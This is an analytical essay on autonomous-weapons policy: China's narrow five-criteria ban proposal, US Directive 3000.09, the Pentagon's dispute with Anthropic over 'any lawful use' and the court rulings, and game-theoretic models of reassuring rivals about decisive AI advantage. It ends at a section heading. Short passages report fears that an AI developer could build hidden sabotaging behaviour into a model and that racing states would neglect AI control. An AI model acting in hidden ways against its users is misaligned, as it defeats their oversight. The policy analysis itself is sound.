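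In a December 2016 position paper, China supported a legally binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons "to fill the legal gap" and named the ban on blinding lasers as a model. In 2017, its delegates urged other governments not to "build the fence after the sheep are eaten", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*.

On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) asked what this covered, the delegation replied that China supported a ban on using the weapons but not on developing or producing them. China still offered more than France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States, which all rejected any move to negotiate new law at the same meeting.

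In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), Elsa Kania, who studied the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out two reasons to be wary of the announcement. Only days earlier, China had submitted a new position paper that no longer included its 2016 call for a protocol. On the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

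The contest was consistent with the offer, because the offer left China free to develop such swarms. The blinding-laser protocol that China had cited does not prohibit development either, only use and transfer. But a ban on use alone does little to reassure a rival, because a country can still keep the weapons ready, as Marshal Voroshilov said the Soviet Union did in 1938.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (August 2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states could ban by treaty, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must comply with humanitarian law and stay "always under human control", and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Each country would choose how to ensure that these requirements are met.

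### What the ban would cover

China proposes to ban only weapons that have all five of these characteristics:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
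5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

Suppose an army has two weapons. One is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until its software finds a rocket launcher, then dives into it. An operator monitors the drone by radio link and can recall it. The other is a swarm of 50 armed drones that hunts air-defence radars. The army has built the swarm to accept no orders after launch, to keep the enemy from jamming it.

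| | Loitering munition | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No, an operator supervises it | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, it looks for launchers | No, it looks for radars |
| Evolution | No, its software is fixed | No, its software is fixed |

The munition has only one of the five characteristics and the swarm has only three, so the ban covers neither. The ban would still not cover the swarm if the army used it against people, because software that attacks only men carrying rifles does not kill regardless of target, even if it sometimes mistakes a shovel for a rifle.

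The fourth criterion weakens the ban most. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so any weapon that met all five criteria would be illegal anyway. It would also be a bad weapon, because it might attack the army that launched it. A manufacturer could exempt almost any weapon from the ban by adding an off switch. China also wrote that the characteristics should include these five but not be "limited to" them, which leaves room for a sixth that would narrow the ban further.

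The swarm doesn't qualify as acceptable either, since nobody can suspend it. China's paper has no rule for a weapon that nobody can stop but that is somewhat selective in its targeting. The loitering munition could fall into the same gap mid-attack if the enemy jammed the operator's link. Delegates at the 2018 talks discussed whether a "stop button" should help define these weapons, according to a UN summary.

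### Waiting for the conditions to ripen

China kept the five-part test unchanged in its contributions to the talks through 2025, according to Gerald Mako's article *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by West Point's Lieber Institute. In 2024, however, China added that it would back a binding treaty only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states had agreed on definitions and scope. It repeated this condition at the United Nations in October 2025. The following month, 156 states voted in committee for a resolution urging the experts to finish their work. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

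China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted later that November, supports continuing the Geneva talks and balancing "legitimate military security needs" against humanitarian concerns. It doesn't mention a ban, but much of it is about clearing landmines, so the omission is only weak evidence that China had changed its mind. China's refusal to sign the Spanish declaration in February 2026 is stronger evidence, because signing would not have created any binding obligations.

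In September 2026 China joined the consensus on the experts' report. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft from December 2025, had described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. That description is far broader than China's five criteria and could cover both the munition and the swarm. Joining the consensus did not commit China to banning either, because the description only sets the scope of the talks. But China had said it was waiting for agreement on definitions, and much of that agreement was now in place.

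China's diplomats did not take the opportunity. On 8 October Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that China favoured "reliable and controllable" military AI, and defended each country's right to choose its own path in developing AI. *中國代表在聯大一委闡述戰略安全和軍控問題政策主張* (2026), Sputnik's Chinese-language report of the speech, does not mention a call for a ban. In November Russia blocked the move to negotiations, so China never had to show whether it thought the conditions were ripe.

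### Kania's reading

In 2018 Kania wrote that China's position showed "a degree of strategic ambiguity and apparent preference for optionality". She argued that a ban on weapons with all five characteristics could be symbolic and implicitly legitimize every other autonomous weapon. She also compared the diplomats' definition with one in a 2011 dictionary of Chinese military terms, which defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The dictionary's definition would cover both example weapons.

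The comparison shows that Chinese officials knew how to write a broader definition, but it doesn't show that they acted in bad faith. An army needs a broad term for all its AI weapons, and a government can sincerely want to ban only a few of them.

Kania also cites as evidence the Chinese military's doctrine of "legal warfare", which treats international law as a way to restrict an adversary and make it look illegitimate. She suggested that China might keep its own programmes while supporting a ban to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose voters care more about the issue.

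Kania did not expect China to deploy fully autonomous weapons, however. The technology was still unreliable, and the People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party, which insists on central control and hesitates to give even officers much discretion. She mentions a Chinese chatbot that went offline after answering "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party.

In Kania's account, China uses strategic ambiguity to stay free to build what it likes. This differs from the American policy on chemical attack, which leaves a threat vague in order to deter. China seems less concerned with deterring through doubt, since its air force advertises a swarm contest instead of hiding its ambitions.

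### Other explanations

China may sincerely want limits, but that wouldn't explain why it would ban only weapons that meet all five criteria. The third and fifth criteria describe a machine beyond human control, which would worry a party that fears losing control of its army. China has also been more willing than the United States to talk about control. At the March 2026 session, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. But a government afraid of unstoppable weapons would want to ban them whether or not they also killed indiscriminately.

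Chinese delegates, however, told interviewers in an academic study excerpted in *China's position on autonomous weapons* that they did not consider the definition narrow. They thought that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries like the United States. This would explain why China wanted to ban use but not development, since a country that thinks it is behind gains if the leading country can't use its weapons while others catch up. It explains the definition less well. The United States could use both the munition and the swarm under China's ban, so a government trying to restrain a stronger rival should have asked for a broader one.

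A desire for diplomatic credit is the motive that best fits China's recent conduct. China risks little by supporting a treaty while Russia and the United States are blocking one. Its support also seems to earn that credit. When the head of Stop Killer Robots named opponents of a binding treaty in November 2026, in a statement quoted by Edwards, she listed the United States, Israel and Russia, but not China.

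China's state media have helped direct blame at the United States and Russia. In *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch for the state news agency Xinhua, Tan (2026) relayed a Washington Post report on the last day of the experts' talks. According to the report, the two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting and made changes faster than smaller delegations could follow. The safeguards they cut included human review of AI-identified targets before a strike. Tan did not report what China's delegates did in that meeting.

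A government can hold all these motives at once. China probably does want to keep control of its own weapons, but its choice of wording makes most sense if it also wants to continue building them while other countries take the blame for the lack of a treaty.

### What a rival can infer

Suppose an American planner believes that China would keep its promise never to use a weapon with all five characteristics. In the earlier hedging example, a rival put its chance of facing autonomous drones at 10 per cent and stopped arming only if that fell below 4 per cent. Let *f* be the share of the danger that a pledge covers and *b* the probability that the other side keeps it. The rival's estimate then falls to

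10% × (1 − *f* × *b*).

The estimate falls below 4 per cent only if *f* × *b* is more than 0.6, so even a pledge that is certain to hold must cover more than 60 per cent of the danger. If China's ban covered 5 per cent, complete trust would lower the estimate only to 9.5 per cent, and the rival would still arm. Perfect inspections would not change this, because the rival mainly fears weapons that the pledge allows. The actual reduction would be even smaller if China could use a permitted weapon for the same job.

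China's description of acceptable weapons is more informative. If Chinese officers really could suspend every weapon at any time, they could call back a swarm that strayed towards an American ship, and an accident would be less likely to start a war. But according to the Lieber Institute article, China, like other major powers, reveals very little about its legal reviews of new weapons. On the article's interpretation, the Chinese position is also closer to having a person supervise a weapon than to having a person approve each attack.

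A rival can reasonably infer that Chinese commanders want to be able to stop their weapons, but not that a person will approve each strike or that China will refrain from building swarms. The way the Party runs its army is better evidence for the first inference than any paper submitted in Geneva.

A vague definition may also make foreign politicians less willing to believe a later, more meaningful Chinese pledge. If they hear only that China supports banning killer robots, they will feel deceived when its swarms appear, even though China has broken no promise.

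### Whether a narrow ban is worth having

The best argument for accepting China's ban is that governments can strengthen a weak agreement later. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the convention's rules on landmines, for example by requiring anti-personnel mines to be detectable. A treaty that included China would also establish that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable whatever their military value.

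But the landmine example shows the limits of this approach. Many governments found the 1996 rules too weak and negotiated the full ban of 1997, which China never joined. A treaty based on the five criteria might also be a step backwards, now that all the parties have accepted a broader description of the weapons. The ICRC (2026) told the experts in August that even their text needed several more "critical elements".

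Seven European countries, including France and Germany, made a rival proposal in 2022 to outlaw lethal systems "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. The radar-hunting swarm might escape this ban too, since a commander ordered the launch. But the Europeans would still regulate the swarm by requiring "appropriate human control", while China would let each country choose its own rules. Common rules on use would matter more than a slightly broader ban for most weapons that armies are likely to build.

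Governments that want a narrow ban as a first step could keep China's first three criteria and drop the other two. The treaty would then prohibit lethal weapons that operate without human control and that nobody can stop. China would find it hard to object in principle, because it already says that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. But the ban would cover the swarm, and perhaps the munition whenever the enemy jammed its link, so armies that expect jamming would probably resist it. If China accepted the ban anyway, that would be much stronger evidence that it sincerely wants limits.

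## American military policy on autonomous weapons and AI contracts

The United States opposes even the narrow ban that China says it supports, but its published rules for its own autonomous weapons are stricter in places than China's proposal. The rules require senior officials to review many of these weapons but don't prohibit any. In 2026 the Pentagon insisted that AI companies let it use their products for any lawful purpose, and cut off one that refused.

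### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), classifies a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it.

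The central rule requires that weapons be designed to allow people "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has used this phrase since 2012, but as *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) points out, it has lacked a clear definition. The rule does not require a person to approve each attack. The commander in the earlier example, who sends drones over a district for six hours, has used judgment in choosing the place and time, and the Pentagon decides whether that is enough.

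Other rules are more specific. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for further instructions. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The weapon must also follow the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The radar-hunting swarm that escaped China's ban would have trouble meeting these rules because it accepts no orders after launch, though its builders might argue that it complies by shutting itself down after an hour.

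Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before the armed forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The officials check the testing, the legal review and the risk to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets, even one made through a software update, requires a new review.

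### Weapons that skip the review

Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. They attack only what an operator has selected, but the operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general to count as such a group, so a missile sent to find any tank of that model is autonomous.

The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and drones, if they fire only at objects and not at people. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means against equipment are exempt too. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the rule on human judgment.

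The exemptions for defensive weapons are reasonable, since a person may be too slow to stop a salvo of missiles. The waiver for urgent need matters more, because commanders are most likely to want an untested autonomous weapon in the middle of a war, when almost any need is urgent.

When the Pentagon released the revision, it said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having procedures but called them an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks, including the lack of accountability. Outsiders, including rivals, can read the review procedure but can't tell how strict the reviews are or which weapons have passed. Nine months after the revision, the Pentagon was staying quiet about the reviews, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

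On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews thereafter. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risk that a quick rewrite might cut testing short or leave commanders less able to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. Yearly reviews help the rules keep up with the technology, but they also give rivals less reason to expect any particular rule to last.

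In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgment rule and the senior reviews into law, making them harder to change. The bill would also require that operators be able to stop a weapon, and would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The nuclear clause would be a binding disavowal, unlike the directive. But Liang says the draft faced an uncertain path through Congress, and that the House version left more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft also largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

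### The Political Declaration of 2023

The State Department issued its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in November 2023. A year later, about 60 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The declaration affirms that military AI must comply with international law, but it does not ban any weapons.

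The declaration suited the United States because it asked other governments to adopt practices that the Pentagon largely had already, so American forces gave up almost nothing. It also had the speed and flexibility that Washington attributes to voluntary rules when it argues for them in Geneva.

A voluntary declaration can lapse without an announcement. The Trump administration refused to sign a similar text in Spain in February 2026, and neither its military AI strategy nor the public text of NSPM-11 mentions the 2023 declaration. American officials may still be following it, but foreign governments have little reason to rely on that.

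### "Any lawful use"

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He did not list any forbidden military uses.

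He also wanted the military to move quickly on AI. The strategy calls military AI a race and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't quite do what people intend. It created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, but only the deputy secretary can grant the waiver it provides for. Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the obstacles the strategy set out to remove.

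"Any lawful use" covers more than current Pentagon policy allows. Fielding an autonomous weapon without the required review would break a Pentagon rule but would not by itself make the weapon illegal under the laws of war. A company that agrees to any lawful use therefore also agrees to any use that later Pentagon policies permit, as long as it is legal.

### Anthropic's two exclusions

Anthropic, an American AI company, makes Claude, a general-purpose model that defence and intelligence agencies began using in 2024. Its terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations, but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could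 not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. In July 2025, with both exclusions in force, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

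On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions, which would mean treating the same company as essential to national security.

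Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The same day, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum justified the designation, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

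According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

| Government measure | Result in court |
|---|---|
| Order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Unlawful (California, 27 August) |
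| Ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Unlawful (California, 27 August) |
| Supply chain designation under a procurement law of 2010 | Unlawful (California, 27 August) |
| Supply chain designation under a law of 2018 | Upheld 2–1 (Washington, D.C., 25 September) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and denied it a fair process. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that they could not trust the company. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

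Judge Gregory Katsas of the appeals court in Washington wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. An earlier order from the same court, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), said that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses prompted the designation.

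The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lin's evidence mainly concerned models already in use, but a company that cannot alter an installed model still trains the next one. Hegseth's strategy calls for deploying new models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to test them for hidden behaviour. However, this concern applies to every supplier, and the record contained little evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its product.

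On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In December 2026, then, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the broader bans have lost in court. Even before Lin's final ruling, the government had told her that contractors could use Claude for other work, according to a law firm's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. That restriction was much narrower than the one Hegseth had announced.

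### Why refuse a limit on something nobody plans to do?

The Pentagon's best reason to object to the exclusion, even if it had no plan to use Claude for autonomous warfare, is that its plans can change faster than it can replace a supplier. If China attacked Taiwan and jammed every radio link in the area, American commanders might want their battle-management software, built on a commercial model, to assign drones to targets without waiting for a person. If military lawyers approved but the contract forbade it, the commanders could break the contract, ask the company for permission during the battle, or replace the model. Replacing it could take months, since the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days for removing Claude from its systems.

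In a court declaration, Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to seek an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its usage policy, but an exception that depends on a company's consent is still a problem for a commander under attack. Thayer's main objection to Lin's decision, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), is that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

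The exclusion's wording adds to the uncertainty because, as Just Security notes, "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. CSIS wants the government to treat the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, a model that only ranks targets might be part of an autonomous weapon, and a cautious officer could avoid uses that Anthropic never meant to forbid.

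Here the Pentagon applied worst-case planning to a supplier instead of a foreign rival. It gave weight to a small chance of needing the excluded use because the loss might be enormous. But it could easily reduce that loss by keeping a second model ready or by not putting Claude into systems that might need full autonomy. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. The need for flexibility is a good reason to buy elsewhere, but a much weaker reason to bar contractors from all business with the company.

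NSPM-11 has since extended the Pentagon's position across national security agencies, which must ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on or prevent its use. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to temporary waivers.

### Who checks the Pentagon

Under these rules, a use of AI is acceptable if it is lawful and the chain of command approves it. Nguyen and Horowitz note that NSPM-11 places accountability within the military rather than with outside regulators. This worries critics because the Pentagon interprets the law for its own weapons, writes the policy and discloses little about its reviews. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

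A supplier's contract, however, is a poor substitute for public oversight. Anthropic is unelected and could not see whether the Pentagon was keeping to its terms. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" is therefore partly justified, but it is an argument for letting elected legislators set the limits rather than for having no limits. Congress could ban the uses that worry it, and the ban would apply to every supplier. Commanders would not have to call a company for permission, and "any lawful use" would exclude whatever Congress had prohibited.

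### What a rival may conclude

A foreign government watching the dispute learns that the Pentagon would rather lose a valued supplier than accept a written limit. How much it can infer from this about American plans depends on what other reasons the Pentagon might have had for refusing.

Suppose a rival puts the chance that the Pentagon plans to let commercial models choose human targets at 10 per cent. It thinks that a Pentagon with such a plan would reject the limit 95 per cent of the time, and that a Pentagon without one would still reject it 60 per cent of the time, because it dislikes suppliers' vetoes. After the refusal, the rival's estimate rises to

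(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 15 per cent.

If the Pentagon had accepted the limit, the same calculation would give about 1.4 per cent, below the 4 per cent at which the rival in the earlier example stopped arming. The real benefit would have been smaller, because the Pentagon could have accepted Anthropic's terms and used another company's model for the excluded work.

The refusal is also weaker evidence of a secret weapons plan if the Pentagon would almost always reject such limits anyway. If it would reject them 90 per cent of the time without a plan, the rival's estimate that one exists rises only from 10 to 10.5 per cent. Lin's finding that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic supports the higher figure, because it suggests that they were defending their authority rather than a plan. A Chinese planner who reads the whole case should not be much more alarmed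 than before, but planners who already assume the worst may remember only that Washington refused to rule out autonomous killing.

In *Operating AI in the Gray Zone*, Plummer (2025) makes a related case for restraint in peacetime competition. Plummer argues that American use of AI for mass deception or election interference would invite others to do the same, and that credible restraint in some areas can bring a lasting advantage in others. The argument applies best to uses that rivals can easily copy. Autonomous drones are increasingly easy to copy, but rivals have strong military reasons to build them whatever the Pentagon's contracts allow.

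### When states show secret capabilities

Refusing to state limits is different from hiding capabilities. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) examines weapons and techniques that work only while they stay secret. Revealing one may impress an adversary but also helps the adversary counter it. Hiding it preserves the advantage in war but brings no benefit in peacetime, because the adversary doesn't know the real balance of power. Green and Long argue that revealing such capabilities can be worthwhile in a long peacetime competition, depending on how unique the capability is and how the adversary is likely to respond.

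Their main case is the Cold War contest over submarines that carried nuclear missiles. If the United States had only one method of finding Soviet submarines, revealing it could leave the navy with no way to find them. With several methods, it could reveal one and still use the others. The choice also depended on how the Soviet navy could respond. The United States would lose more by revealing a method if the Soviets could soon build quieter submarines. If they needed decades to do so, or could not afford it, they would have to keep operating submarines they knew were vulnerable.

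Military software gives mixed results on both tests. A state should keep a flaw in an enemy's air-defence network secret, because it may be the only way in and the enemy can repair it within days of learning about it. The state should also keep secret the exact features that a targeting program uses to recognise a launcher, because a coat of paint or a decoy might defeat the program. But it loses little by showing off a large force of autonomous drones, provided that the code stays hidden. Several countries are building such drones, and a rival needs factories and trained crews to respond, not just a software update.

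The Pentagon behaves roughly this way. Hegseth's strategy publicly names Swarm Forge, a project to develop new ways of fighting with AI, but puts other projects in classified annexes. In September 2026 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Two months later an internal memo set deadlines for organising it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The commercial models are hardly secret, since the Pentagon wants them within a month of their public release, but a rival can't see how officers use them or which weapons have passed review.

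Publicity has other uses too, such as attracting start-ups and persuading Congress to pay, so these announcements are only modest evidence for the theory.

Considering how a rival would respond also shows which limits are risky to declare. If the Pentagon promised that its drones would always wait for a person's approval, an enemy would know that jamming their radio links could stop them. But a promise not to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans would give a foreign enemy nothing to exploit. The Pentagon rejected both of Anthropic's exclusions, including the one on mass surveillance, so a wish to keep rivals guessing can't be its main reason. A wish to keep its freedom of action and its authority to decide for itself better explains the refusal.

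## Reassuring rivals about much more powerful AI

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about AI models that already exist. Several American companies are trying to build far more capable ones that would outperform people at most or all mental work. Some strategists think the first country to get them could dominate every other. A rival that believed this would worry more about surviving as an independent state than about whether American drones wait for a person's approval.

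Patell and Guest consider how the United States could answer this fear by showing that it would not use such an advantage to threaten other states' survival. They claim only that this policy deserves comparison with the alternatives, not that it is the best one. The best-known alternative relies on threats to sabotage AI projects.

### Why a rival might attack first

A state that expects to be at another's mercy in a few years may prefer to fight while it still can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two examples from the early nuclear age, neither of which led to an attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

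The fear with AI is that one country could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let it get its way across every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why even a nuclear-armed rival might risk attacking to prevent this. If American AI could defeat the rival's nuclear forces, the rival would lose the threat of retaliation that protects it, so it would have to act before the AI was finished. It might hope to keep an attack limited by hacking data centres or hitting chip factories with conventional weapons, and gamble that Washington would not reply with nuclear ones.

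The rival could instead try to build much more powerful AI first. Katzke and Futerman expect countries in a close race to move resources from research on controlling AI to research on making it more capable. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control of their AI to avoid falling behind.

Many analysts doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. A country would have to reduce the expected damage from nuclear retaliation to an acceptable level, and missing a few submarines could prevent that. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such an attempt even by superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Others think spies would soon erase any lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report both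 arguments and add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless computing. But they point out that Kennedy risked nuclear war over Cuba, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

A mistaken fear could still start a war. Chinese military researchers treated the success of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a sign of American state power, although a private company, Google DeepMind, had built it.

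### Promises that cost something

Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten other states' survival, even with AI that would make it easy. The United States could still build the AI and defend itself. They argue that Americans would benefit from avoiding a war, in response to those who would call restraint a concession to adversaries. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes chose its nuclear forces for stability instead of for the ability to win.

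A promise of restraint would be cheap talk on its own, so Patell and Guest examine four ways of attaching a cost to it:

| Type of cost | When the government pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | The penalty may be too small |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | An aggressive government would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | An aggressive government would pay too |
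| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | The sum may be too small |

Sunk costs help to make threats believable, because a government that doesn't mean to fight won't want to pay for mobilising troops. They don't reassure rivals about a decisive advantage, because an aggressive United States would make any sacrifice that a restrained one would. Both would want to avoid a preventive attack, and the aggressive one would want this more because it would expect to dominate its rivals later. Nixon made a real sacrifice by destroying American biological weapons after his 1969 pledge, and the Soviets may still have disbelieved him.

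The United States could also try to make itself unable to dominate others, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build only AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to use them no matter who gives the order. A rival that believed this would have nothing left to fear from American AI. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and the United States would also have to prove that it was not hiding other systems. An AI limited to harmless science might still discover something with military uses, or help to build a successor without the limits. The technology needed to pass the limits on to each new generation could also be dangerous, since someone could use it to make bad goals permanent.

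### Two obstacles

Patell and Guest call the first obstacle the power shift problem. A penalty that would deter the United States from breaking a promise today may not deter it once it has powerful AI. A deposit that looks enormous now could be trivial if AI had multiplied the US economy. Foreign governments can punish a broken promise because the United States will need their cooperation again, but it might not need it if it could dominate them. American voters might not mind a broken promise to China either, especially if they gained from it.

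The second obstacle, the type shift problem, is that leaders' aims may change. The next president may be more aggressive than this one, and the same officials may become more ambitious as domination becomes possible. No government has ever held such power, so rivals have no precedent for how a government would behave with it.

### When a promise would reassure

An appendix to the paper models these obstacles as a game between two countries, A and B. A expects to gain a decisive advantage, and B must decide whether to attack first. Only A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive.

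1. A makes a promise not to use its advantage, with a penalty *m* if it breaks the promise.
2. B attacks or waits. An attack costs each side *c* and ends the game.
3. If B has waited, A gets its advantage and decides whether to use it.

If A uses the advantage, B loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than an attack would have cost it. An aggressive A gains *V*<sub>D</sub> from domination but pays the penalty. If A holds back, neither side gains or loses anything. An aggressive A therefore keeps its promise only if

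*V*<sub>D</sub> ≤ *m*.

Suppose an aggressive A would gain 100 from domination, B would lose 200, and each side would lose 20 in an attack. If angering allies and voters carries a penalty of 10, A breaks its promise and comes out 90 ahead. If the penalty is 110, A would lose 10 by breaking its promise, so it holds back and B can safely wait.

With the larger penalty, both restrained and aggressive governments make the promise and keep it, so the penalty works without B learning anything about A's character. The exception is when aggressive leaders are so afraid of losing their lead by not using it that they would rather fight at once than be bound by the promise. In the example, this requires a penalty of at least 120 and a loss of at least 20 from leaving the advantage unused. Only a restrained government would then make the promise, so B would learn from it that A is restrained.

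For the second obstacle, let *p* be the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive before it gets its advantage. If nothing stops such an A, B expects to lose *p* × *V*<sub>B</sub> by waiting, so it waits only if

*p* ≤ *c* ÷ *V*<sub>B</sub>.

With the figures above, the limit on *p* is 20 ÷ 200, or 10 per cent. Patell and Guest treat this as a separate difficulty, but a penalty of 110 would restrain a president who turned aggressive later as well as one who was aggressive from the start. The limit matters when the penalty is too small to restrain a president, or becomes too small because new leaders value domination so highly. Patell and Guest expect ordinary penalties to fall well short, so a rival would usually have to rely on its estimate of American intentions.

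### How a rival's doubts help

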